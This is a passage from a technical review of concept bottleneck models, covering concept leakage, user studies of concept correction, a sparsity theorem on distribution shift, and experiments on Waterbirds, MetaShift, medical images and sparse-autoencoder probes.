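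The results were much worse for the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues when CLIP labelled the same twelve concepts. Setting every concept to its true value lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to guessing. With concepts written by a language model, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's own concept scores to present or absent. The robot and the predicted concepts stayed the same, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. As in the snipe example, the classifier depends on the exact size of the scores, which any yes-or-no answer discards, even a correct one. They found the same drop on two real datasets.

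Corrections also have to fix the right concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that inspected the picture. Each was right about 80% of the time. With the first two lists, the expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's produced only 11%. The language model's answers about the robot's knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were guesses.

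Concepts helped most in a task they define completely. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check whether a filled-in Sudoku was valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models could leave low-confidence boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of the rest. At the higher of two image resolutions, the CBM decided 80% of the boards without help, compared with 3% for a standard network. Leakage can add little in a task like this, where the concept list is complete and the labels are reliable.

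These corrections were all simulated. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested real people, with 705 participants in two studies. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Each participant classified ten items in one of four conditions:

- without help
- with the model's predicted class
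- with the class and six concepts marked as detected or not
- with the same information and the option to change the concepts and see the new prediction

The model was right on eight of the ten items. The table gives the participants' own accuracy.

| Task | No help | Class only | Class and concepts | Concepts that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

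People did clearly better with concepts than with no help in both tasks, but the overall differences between showing concepts and showing only the class were not statistically significant. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the class. This suggests that concepts can help people notice a mistake, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the sparrow study did not replicate it.

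About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the class, a difference that was again only narrowly significant (p = 0.049). The people who remained may just have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that care is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails. That argument is partly convincing, but care may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

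In the sparrow task, people used the corrections sensibly, changing 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. But the conditions were favourable. The model had only six concepts and learned them from human labels, and the researchers chose photographs in which every feature was visible and checked the labels by hand. The small benefit they found is therefore not evidence that people would benefit from a classifier that gets most of its listed concepts wrong. Bogani and colleagues warn that inaccurate concepts may reduce trust, and with it the value of the model's advice.

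### How builders of these models reply

The reply with the best evidence is that CLIP's scores are at fault and better supervision would correct them. With Bernoulli gates on CUB, replacing CLIP's scores with those of the trained predictor raised precision from 0.18 to 0.54 and slightly improved accuracy. In the robot task, corrections helped the CBM trained on true labels and harmed the one trained on CLIP's. But almost half of the concepts marked by the best CUB classifier were still wrong, and the classifier needed 312 labels for every training photograph. Supervision also does not limit what other information a score contains, as the jointly trained x-ray models showed.

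Another reply is to lower the NEC, so that each class uses few weights. This usually exposes random concepts, but a single score can still encode the class, as in the "striped wing" classifier, which leaks with an NEC below 1. De Santis and colleagues found a real case in the object-detector method, whose class-dependent labels made even random words work as concepts.

The results of Panousis and Marcos also suggest that shorter concept lists help a reader mainly when the concept scores are already good. They gave the label-free model CUB's attributes as its concepts, and precision was 0.15 when about 10% of the concepts counted as active. Raising the threshold until fewer than 2% were active increased precision only to 0.19, while accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.1%. In another test, they kept only the four highest-scoring concepts for each image, and precision was 0.80 with the trained predictor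 and 0.22 with CLIP. This evidence is indirect, because the tests shorten the list for each image and do not retrain the model at a lower NEC.

Another approach is to add a side channel, an extra path that carries information the concepts lack, so that the concept scores don't have to carry it. If the path is separate, the scores can in principle represent only their named concepts, but part of the decision is then a black box. Someone would have to measure how much of the accuracy depends on the side channel before treating the listed concepts as an explanation.

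Concept embedding models instead put the extra information inside the concepts, representing each one by a list of numbers rather than a single score. Almudévar and colleagues found that these models often leak more than ordinary CBMs and, on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, more than a standard network. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues tested three models that pass extra image information to the classifier. When the list of concepts was incomplete, none beat the standard network, even after perfect corrections. Such models may recover accuracy, but they lose much of the benefit of a bottleneck.

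*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) challenges the critics most directly, arguing that the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive. Concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, so a model needs some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction. The paper proposes a training objective that encourages this benign leakage.

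He is right that removing all leakage can badly hurt accuracy, as the collapse on MPI3D shows. Whether the remaining leakage is benign depends on what the model is for. If people only need to correct concepts and get a better answer, the rounding test in the robot task is a practical check. A model that stays accurate when its concept scores are rounded to yes or no can safely accept such corrections, and the label-free model failed this test. If people read the concepts to learn why the classifier made its decision, accuracy after corrections is not enough, because a model could have it and still list "red crown" for a bird without one.

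## The case that relying on few, well-chosen concepts protects against shift

A change in the data can mislead a classifier only if it affects something the classifier depends on. A classifier that recognises waterbirds only by their webbed feet and hooked bills gives the same answer on a lake and on a lawn. A linear probe uses all 768 numbers in the embedding, so its answer depends on much of what the picture contains. Supporters of sparse CBMs therefore expect a short list of concepts to protect against distribution shift, if it contains the right ones.

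### A theorem about rules that use few features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They start from a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the data is to answer according to the animal. Another is to answer according to the animal if the pixel is red and give the opposite answer otherwise. Both rules fit the training data equally well, but the second is wrong on every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. A preference for rules with few features selects the first rule, because the second uses the pixel as well as the animal.

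The theorem covers inputs with n features and yes-or-no rules that use at most k of them. It assumes that the true rule f is of this kind. The learner sees random labelled examples from the source and may pick any k-feature rule h that gets all of them right. Suppose that

number of examples ≥ c × (V + k log n) / ε × log(1 / (δε))

where c is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has an error of at most ε on any target where the features used by h or f have the same joint distribution as in the source. All other features can change in any way. V is the VC dimension of the rules on k features, which is the size of the largest set of examples that those rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the rules are. For rules that compare a weighted sum of k features with a threshold, V is k + 1.

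The proof has three steps:

1. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose the k features, so the possible rules form at most nᵏ families, each with VC dimension V. Aaronson and colleagues show that all the families together have a VC dimension of at most 4V + 10k ln n.
2. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that, with enough examples for the VC dimension, every rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε on new data from the same source.
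3. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that h or f uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in the target, h and f disagree equally often there.

The table compares two levels of sparsity for weighted sums with n = 1,000 features.

| | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| V + k ln n | 80 | 792 |
| Upper bound on the VC dimension, 4V + 10k ln n | 735 | 7,312 |
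| Features whose joint distribution must not change | at most 20 | at most 200 |

The formula implies that a rule with 10 features needs about a tenth as many examples as a rule with 100. This comparison is not very reliable, because the bound for k = 100 is much too loose. Even weighted sums of all 1,000 features have a VC dimension of only 1,001.

The last row matters more for distribution shift, and it does not depend on any constants. The theorem requires each combination of features to be as common in the target as in the source. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million possible combinations, and 200 have about 10⁶⁰.

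Real datasets would rarely meet this condition exactly, even for 20 features, so Aaronson and colleagues prove a version that tolerates some change. It requires that any set of combinations of the relevant features with a probability of at least ε in the target has at least r times that probability in the source. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of about 1/r. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of birds match their background in the source but only 50% do in the target. Mismatched birds then make up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, so r is 0.1, and about ten times as many examples are enough.

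Both versions assume that h makes no mistakes on the training data, which is rare in practice. A further version drops this assumption and bounds the target error by

(opt + λ) / r + ε

Here opt is the lowest source error of any k-feature rule, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error for a single k-feature rule. With r = 0.1, an opt of 2% and a λ of 4%, the bound is above 60%, which is worse than guessing. So the guarantee is strong only when the rule is nearly perfect or the relevant features barely change.

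### Predicting income in another state

Aaronson and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used 81,451 people in California for training and 58,797 people in Texas for testing. They turned 29 attributes into 711 columns, of which 287 came from the ten attributes researchers normally use for this task. An absolute-value penalty controlled how many columns received a non-zero weight. The table shows results for some of the 17 penalty strengths they tried, averaged over five random splits. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two income groups.

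| Columns used | California, held-out people (%) | Texas (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 0.8 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 0.7 |
| 164 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 0.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 1.2 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 2.3 |
| 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 | 4.8 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 10.3 |

The densest model's accuracy fell by more than 10 points in Texas, and nothing in the Californian results indicated that it would. Accuracy in Texas was highest with about 102 columns, which is far fewer than 711 but still far too many to read at a glance.

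The results support moderate sparsity more than extreme sparsity. The difference in accuracy between the states was almost the same with 8 columns as with 164, so within that range a shorter list lowered accuracy without making the model more robust. The number of columns cannot explain the whole effect. At the two weakest penalties, the models used 701 and 702 columns, but accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, and a large weight on a column that is rare in California could cause many errors in a state where it is common.

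Aaronson and colleagues found that the models with more than about 100 columns began to use columns whose frequency differed greatly between the states. They describe this as an association, not a test of the theorem, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which features the true rule uses.

### When the shortcut is as simple as the truth

The theorem offers little help with the best-known failure in this field. Suppose every waterbird in the source appears on water and every landbird on land. The rules "waterbird if there is water" and "waterbird if it has webbed feet" each use one feature and fit every training image, so with k = 1 the learner can pick either.

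If the classifier picks water, the guarantee covers only target distributions where webbed feet and water still occur together. Choi and colleagues completely reverse the pairing in their version of Waterbirds, so the shortcut rule is wrong on every image. If half the birds are waterbirds, webbed feet and water are each as common as before, and only their combination has changed. Sparsity excludes rules that add an irrelevant feature to the right one, as in the red pixel example, but not rules that replace the right feature with a shortcut. If the true rule needs both the feet and the bill, the shortcut is sparser because it needs only water.

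Single-feature shortcuts also occur in real data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the SAE features that best separate the classes in many text datasets. In one dataset, a single feature separated human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. This feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

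A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the training data contain counterexamples, because concept scores contain errors. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), point out that noise in one score distorts the weights of all the others. For example, suppose half the birds in a dataset are waterbirds and 95% of birds appear on the matching background. Webbed feet and water are each scored +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the class depends only on the feet. If the feet are scored perfectly, a least-squares fit gives them a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.

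Adding random errors to the score for the feet, with a quarter of the variance of the feet themselves, changes the weights to 0.43 for the feet and 0.51 for water. Limiting the classifier to one concept makes the result worse, because it keeps water and removes the right concept, the feet. On the source data, water has a correlation of 0.90 with the class, compared with 0.89 for the noisy score.

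### What counts as a feature

The theorem takes the n features as given. In a CBM, the features are scores that a network computes from the whole image. If the score for "webbed feet" rises whenever the picture contains water, changing the background changes the distribution of that score, even though the feet are the same. The theorem's condition then fails even for a classifier that uses only this one, correctly chosen concept. Whether scores stay correct when images change has to be measured.

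How simple a rule looks also depends on which features are treated as basic. Aaronson and colleagues connect their work to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1946. He later stated it with an invented word, "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald that people have seen fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The green rule looks simpler only to someone who treats green as a basic feature and grue as a combination of colour and time. Similarly, "webbed feet" counts as one feature in a CBM because the concept layer has a row for it.

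To avoid this dependence, Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, whatever the coordinates. A CBM uses an embedding in a similar way, but the extended theorem doesn't favour a CBM over a linear probe. With two classes, a linear probe compares one weighted sum with a threshold, so it depends on a single direction no matter how many numbers enter the sum. By this measure, it is already as sparse as a rule can be.

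The case for concepts therefore needs the further assumption that directions with human names keep their distribution, and their relation to the class, more reliably than other directions do. The theorem does not address this assumption, so support has to come from experiments.

### Concepts that many classes share

Koh and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with a dataset they called TravelingBirds. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places, giving each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen kind of place. In training, all black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the places among the species, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops. The table compares the results with those of the same kinds of model trained and tested on the original photographs.

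| Model | Species errors, original (%) | Species errors, TravelingBirds (%) | Concept errors, original (%) | Concept errors, TravelingBirds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 | | |
| CBM, joint training | 19.9 | 48.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| CBM, sequential training | 24.3 | 49.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| CBM, independent training | 24.0 | 48.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The CBMs had higher error rates than the standard network on the original photographs, but their error rates on TravelingBirds were 13 to 15 points lower. Koh and colleagues attribute this advantage to the fact that species share concepts, so each concept appears against many backgrounds in training.

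Sharing concepts across species makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. All birds of a species have the same concept labels, and each species has its own kind of place, so in training the background still determines every concept label. A network could learn which places go with black wings. The rise in concept errors from about 4 to about 8 of the 112 concepts per bird suggests that this happened to some extent, though some of the increase may come from the pasting.

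TravelingBirds provides good evidence that learning from well-chosen concepts can help, but it does not test sparsity, because the last layer of these CBMs can use all 112 concepts for every species. It also does not show whether the bottleneck is necessary, because the CBMs learned from concept labels that the standard network never received. A fairer comparison would include a network that learns the concepts as a side task but does not have to use them to predict the species. Koh and colleagues trained such a network on the original photographs, but on TravelingBirds they compared only the standard network and the three CBMs.

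### Short lists of chosen concepts

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar studied short concept lists chosen for the task. They compared a CBM on CLIP embeddings with a linear classifier on the same embeddings, in theory and then in experiments.

Their theory assumes that the true answer is a weighted sum of the d numbers in the embedding, without noise, and that the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions. Both models fit their weights by least squares to N examples. For a CBM with m concepts, they derive this expected squared error:

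CBM error = (1 − N(d − m) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) × probe error + N × (1/d + (d − N) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) × q

The part of the true weights that no combination of the listed concepts can reproduce has squared length q. With an embedding of 512 numbers and 100 examples, the factor in front of the probe error is 0.81 for a list of 20 concepts and 0.96 for a list of 400, so the shorter list is better if q is zero. The factor in front of q rises from 0.35 with 100 examples to 0.95 with 400 examples, so a gap in the list matters more as the data grow.

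The formula cannot be exactly right. If q is zero and there is no noise, 100 examples are more than enough to solve for 20 weights, so the CBM's error should be 0, not 81% of the probe's. The proof treats the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices as the product of their pseudoinverses, which is not generally true. This mistake understates the advantage of a complete short list. The trade-off is still plausible, and the experiments show it. On CIFAR-10, short lists did better with few training images and longer lists did better with many. On CUB and two other datasets, the CBM beat the linear classifier with fewer than about ten images per class and lost to it with more.

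The paper also derives a result for distribution shift. If something like the indoor or outdoor setting influences both the image and the class labels in the source data, the resulting bias in the classifier is proportional to the overlap between the concept directions and the direction of that setting. A concept perpendicular to "indoors" in the embedding space adds no bias. A good concept list should therefore contain only concepts unrelated to the setting.

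They tested this on cats and dogs from MetaShift. Most training images showed cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and exceptions made up 0%, 1%, 7% or 13% of about 1,700 images. GPT-4 proposed 25 concepts, such as "floppy ears" and "thick whiskers", and an automatic filter kept those that improved the fit. The CBM was more accurate than the linear classifier, by a larger margin when there were fewer exceptions.

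In another test, the animals or vehicles appeared in new surroundings, for instance dogs with shelves or horses in barns. The CBM was more accurate in all 12 combinations of training and test data, usually by more than 10 points. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also trained on 750 CIFAR-10 images and tested on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The CBM reached 78.8% accuracy and the linear classifier 70.4%.

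These are the results that best fit the claim about few, well-chosen concepts, but three features of the design favour the CBM:

- **A person kept the shortcut out.** Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar checked by hand that no concept in the cat-and-dog list described the surroundings. The automatic filter would not have done this, because it keeps whatever lowers the error on source data, and "indoors" would lower it considerably.
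- **The linear classifier was weak.** It fitted 512 weights per class by least squares without any penalty, in one case to only 750 images. Such a fit is unstable, and a penalty on large weights might have closed part of the gap. A comparison with an equally small number of random directions would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of concepts.
- **The tests with new surroundings contain only one class.** For cats and dogs, every test image shows a dog, so a model that leans towards "dog" does well whatever the reason.

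The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparison avoids the last problem, because its test images cover all ten classes.

### Medical concepts

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tested chosen concepts under much harsher conditions. They built ten two-class datasets from chest x-rays and pictures of skin lesions. In each dataset's training data, the class matched an irrelevant property, such as the patient's sex, age or hospital, and in the test data the match was reversed. For example, all the positive x-rays in the training data might come from men and all the negative ones from women, with the reverse in the test data.

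The KnoBo model gets its concepts from 5.5 million articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. A search program uses the class names to find passages, and GPT-4 turns them into concepts written as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The program then searches for more passages using the new concepts, and the process repeats until there are 150 concepts.

Yang and colleagues learned the x-ray concepts from a separate collection of 377,110 x-rays with doctors' reports. A language model read the reports and marked which concepts they implied, and a logistic regression learned to predict each concept from the image embedding. They had no reports for the skin lesions, so they used captions written by a multimodal model. A final linear layer combines the concept scores. During training, a penalty pulls each of its weights towards +1 or −1, depending on whether a language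 model judged that the concept counts for or against the class.

The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets of each kind. All the test sets are balanced, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | X-rays, source (%) | X-rays, reversed (%) | Skin, source (%) | Skin, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
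| LaBo, a CBM with concepts selected on the source data | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| KnoBo's concepts plus a black-box path | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
| Network trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

KnoBo was more accurate than the linear probe on the reversed data, by 28 points on x-rays and 18 on skin lesions, but lost about 6 points on the source data. Its largest gain on skin lesions came when the misleading property was the hospital, where KnoBo reached 77.5% and the linear probe 27.1%. On data without an artificial link, KnoBo was less accurate than the linear probe, by 0.7 points on x-rays and 4.7 on skin lesions.

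LaBo is also a CBM but did little better than the linear probe, so a bottleneck alone does not explain the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's concepts inherited bias from the source data used to select them. A model with KnoBo's concepts and an extra black-box path performed like the linear probe, presumably because training could still use the shortcut through that path. But this model also scored its concepts with CLIP instead of the trained predictors, so the extra path may not be the only cause.

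The most informative comparison is with the network without a bottleneck, which learned from the same concept data as KnoBo but classified from its ordinary features. It achieved 24 of KnoBo's 28 points of improvement on x-rays, but only 7 of 18 on skin lesions. Much of the protection on x-rays therefore seems to come from additional training data that lacked the artificial link between class and patient group. On skin lesions, the bottleneck itself appears to matter more.

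The medical literature contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Accuracy averaged over source and reversed data was 72.9% on x-rays and 78.4% on skin lesions when GPT-4 wrote the concepts without reading any articles, and 74.3% and 78.3% when it used PubMed. In both cases, GPT-4 described signs of disease without looking at the biased data.

KnoBo is still not robust to every shift. On x-rays, its accuracy was only 38.8% when the misleading property was the patient's age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position, both worse than guessing. Using a list of clinical signs as the concepts does not stop the misleading property from affecting the concept scores.

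### Separating the number of concepts from the choice

KnoBo's protection cannot come from weight sparsity, because its final layer pulls all 150 weights away from zero. Yang and colleagues also compared KnoBo with a linear probe, giving KnoBo randomly selected concepts and the probe the same number of randomly selected embedding features. KnoBo was more accurate at every number of inputs they tried, so the difference came from the kind of input.

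Kantamneni and colleagues studied the opposite case, a classifier that uses few features but not ones chosen for robustness. They ran text through Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and used an SAE to turn its internal activations into about 131,000 features. For each task, they kept the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them, with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. They compared this sparse probe with a dense logistic regression on the original activations.

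They had expected the SAE features to help on difficult data, because a feature that matches a concept should be a better basis for a general rule than a raw activation. To test this under distribution shift, they trained both probes on eight tasks and changed the test data. They changed the language of the text in three tasks. In three others, about historical figures, they altered the names or replaced the people with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. Overall, the dense probes did better on the changed data.

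The sparse probes may have done worse under the shift partly because they had picked up shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by removing features that a language model labeled irrelevant, but this recovered only a small part of the loss.

The main problem was that relevant features stopped working. One task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on the French translations. When the researchers tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The French texts mentioned living rooms as often as the English ones, but the feature's distribution had changed, so the sparsity theorem's condition no longer held. A dense probe can use many other activations that respond to the same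 idea, some of which may work in both languages.

This may be a common weakness of SAE features. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that a feature from conversations, linked to a chat model's refusals, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that concepts an SAE finds in one kind of data may not apply to another.

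The text experiments are limited evidence about distribution shift because the sparse probes usually performed worse even without a shift. On ordinary test data, they beat the best alternative method on only 2.2% of the datasets. Some of their disadvantage on the shifted data may therefore come from this lower baseline accuracy. The features also came from an automatic rule that used only source data, much like the selection in LaBo, so the experiments do not test a short list written and checked by a knowledgeable person.

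## The case that a concept bottleneck gives no protection of its own

The results in favour of concept bottlenecks came mostly from models whose concepts people had labelled or chosen with care. The most direct evidence against them comes from CBMs built with standard methods. In *CONDA*, the published version of the paper that divides shifts into low-level and concept-level ones, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of CBM on source data and compared them with two black boxes on shifted data. The CBMs were often no more robust than the black boxes and sometimes much less robust. They then proposed a method, also called CONDA, for adapting a CBM to new data without labels.

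### Three bottlenecks and two black boxes

All the classifiers for a dataset used the same frozen backbone. For Waterbirds and MetaShift it was CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. For the CIFAR datasets it was a version of that encoder fine-tuned to resist small adversarial changes to the image, and for Camelyon17 it was BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on medical images and text. Choi and colleagues built these CBMs on each backbone:

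- **Post-hoc CBM:** the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which fits concept vectors to example images. For Waterbirds, the concepts were kinds of nature, colour and texture.
- **Learned concepts:** a 2020 method by Yeh and colleagues, which optimises the concept directions so that their scores predict the class as well as possible. The concepts have no names to begin with.
- **Label-free CBM:** the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, with a concept list written by GPT-3.

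One black box was a linear probe. The other was a zero-shot classifier, which embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class and picks the class whose phrase is closest to the image. It is not trained on the source data, so it cannot learn a shortcut from that data.

The table gives accuracy on the source and then on the target, before any adaptation. Each figure is the average per-class accuracy over ten runs.

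| Source → target | Zero-shot (%) | Linear probe (%) | Post-hoc CBM (%) | Learned concepts (%) | Label-free CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10-C | 91.2 → 66.7 | 93.3 → 84.1 | 92.6 → 82.6 | 96.3 → 89.8 | 95.2 → 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100-C | 62.7 → 51.9 | 66.7 → 55.3 | 66.0 → 51.5 | 83.9 → 72.3 | 68.4 → 52.2 |
| Waterbirds, backgrounds reversed | 82.6 → 61.1 | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 98.8 → 45.0 | 98.8 → 46.2 |
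| MetaShift, animals with shelves | 95.7 → 94.7 | 97.3 → 80.4 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 97.2 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 83.7 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 77.7 → 84.6 | 92.1 → 93.7 | 89.1 → 89.7 | 97.0 → 95.0 | 94.2 → 91.8 |

### The collapse on Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, the post-hoc CBM was as accurate as the linear probe on the source data but 22 points less accurate on the target. The probe's target accuracy was just above the 50% that guessing would give, while all three CBMs fell below 50% because the backgrounds misled them.

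Accuracy on the worst class, which Choi and colleagues call the worst group, was 27.8% for the post-hoc CBM and 44.7% for the linear probe. Each class in this target set has only one kind of background, so the worst class is also the worst pairing of bird and background. But these figures are not comparable with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found for a standard network, because that network was trained with some birds on the wrong background and the source data here had none.

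Without such exceptions the sparsity theorem gives no protection, and what a classifier learns depends largely on what it can express. The linear probe could use any direction in the embedding, including those for feet and bills. The post-hoc CBM could use only the concepts on its list, and Choi and colleagues confirm that none of them related to birds. Its fall to 32.0% shows what happens when the concept list describes mainly the scenery, but it is weak evidence about how a CBM would perform with a list that starts with "webbed feet".

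The label-free CBM is a fairer test, because GPT-3 wrote its concepts for the task. It still scored 8 points lower than the probe on the target. One possible reason is that the prompt about things commonly seen around each class can add "water" to the concept list.

The zero-shot classifier also lost more than 21 points, although it was not trained on the source data. CLIP evidently associates the word "waterbird" with water. Concepts scored through CLIP's text embeddings may have the same problem, no matter who writes the concept list.

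### Results that point the other way

On MetaShift, all three CBMs were more accurate than the linear probe on the target data (83.7% to 90.5%, compared with 80.4%), and their lead was larger on the worst class (73.9% to 84.8%, compared with 65.3%). Choi and colleagues write that CBMs' performance drops particularly severely under concept-level shifts, but this describes only one of their two datasets with such shifts. The MetaShift target set has just 541 images, so the label-free CBM's lead of about 3 points amounts to roughly 18 images, though the 10-point lead of the learned concepts is harder to dismiss.

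The contrast may arise because the shortcut points to the wrong class in the Waterbirds target but is mostly missing in the MetaShift target. A cat on a shelf has no bed behind it to suggest "cat", but it also has no bench or bike to suggest "dog". A classifier that relies on furniture therefore loses some of its evidence for "cat" without gaining evidence for "dog".

No CBM's accuracy collapsed on Camelyon17. The post-hoc CBM and the linear probe were slightly more accurate at the new hospital than on the source data. Camelyon17 is the only one of the five shifts that arose in practice, so it would be a mistake to generalise from Waterbirds to every shift.

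The choice of backbone mattered more on Camelyon17 than the bottleneck did. Choi and colleagues repeated the test with MedCLIP, which was trained on chest x-rays and is poorly suited to tissue slides. Accuracy at the new hospital fell from 79.9% to 68.4% for the linear probe, from 76.9% to 67.4% for the post-hoc CBM, and from 79.2% to 66.3% for the label-free CBM.

Under the mild corruptions in the CIFAR tests, the two CBMs with named concepts lost somewhat more accuracy than the linear probe. The probe lost 9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 on CIFAR-100-C. The post-hoc CBM lost 10 and 14, and the label-free CBM lost 14 and 16.

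The model with learned concepts held up best in these tests and on Camelyon17, where it beat both black boxes. Its concepts are also the hardest of the three models' to read. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be interpretable, because the method optimises them for accuracy. The model's robustness is therefore hardly evidence that readable concepts protect a classifier.

The paper's CIFAR-100 result also raises doubt about the comparison. The model with learned concepts beat the linear probe by 17 points on the source data, although a linear probe can represent any classifier that a linear CBM can. Either the probe was poorly trained or that model was not purely linear. A better probe might have widened or narrowed the gaps.

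Choi and colleagues also do not compare sparser and denser versions of the same unadapted CBM, so their results do not show whether a lower NEC would have helped or harmed.

Other researchers agree with the general conclusion. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a post-hoc CBM with a standard classifier on the same backbone and concludes that interpretability does not by itself bring robustness. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that CBMs lose accuracy when training and test data differ. Adding a concept layer to a backbone is therefore not enough to make it robust. This is consistent with the TravelingBirds result, where CBMs trained on human concept labels did better than a standard network.

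### Telling the failures apart

Choi and colleagues define the three ways in which a shift can break a CBM by comparing distributions in the source and the target:

- **The concept scores move.** The distribution of concept scores changes under a low-level shift.
- **The weights rely on the wrong concepts.** With the given weights, the distribution of predictions changes under a concept-level shift.
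- **The list is incomplete.** No choice of weights would keep the distribution of predictions the same.

These definitions are too easy to satisfy. Suppose half the birds in both datasets are waterbirds, and a classifier answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gives that answer for half the source images and half the target images, so the distribution of predictions is unchanged. But every prediction on the target images is wrong, because their backgrounds are reversed. A classifier that always answers "landbird" also satisfies the definitions, whatever its concepts are. A usable definition would also have to require correct predictions.

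The distinction is still useful because each failure requires a different repair. If the concept scores have shifted, C must be corrected. If the weights are wrong, W must change. If the concept list is incomplete, the model needs new concepts. CONDA attempts all three repairs.

### Adapting without labels

CONDA is a form of test-time adaptation, which means it changes a trained model using only the unlabelled data the model receives in use. For each batch of target images, it adjusts the CBM, predicts the classes of those images, and keeps the adjustments for the next batch.

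The adjustments require a guess at each image's class, called a pseudo-label. Choi and colleagues considered using the CBM's own predictions but expected them to be poor, because the CBM is often the part that fails under the shift. Instead, they run the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe on each image and use the more confident prediction.

**Concept-score alignment** then changes the concept directions in C so that each class gets the same kind of scores as in the source data. This step does not need the source images, but it does need the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the concept scores for each class. It measures how far an image's concept scores s lie from class y by the squared Mahalanobis distance:

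D(s, y) = (s − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (s − μ_y)

This distance counts a deviation from the class average as large if the scores in that class rarely vary so much. The step minimises the following quantity, with the first term averaged over the batch:

log (D to the pseudo-label's class / average D to the other classes) + λ × (squared change in C)

The second term keeps the concepts close to their original directions. Suppose waterbirds average 0.8 on "webbed feet" and 0.6 on "hooked bill", and landbirds average 0.2 on both. The standard deviations are 0.1 for the feet and 0.2 for the bill in both classes, and the two scores are uncorrelated. A blurred photograph of a waterbird scores 0.6 on both concepts.

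| | Distance to waterbirds | Distance to landbirds | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Webbed feet" scores 0.6 | 4 | 20 | −1.6 |
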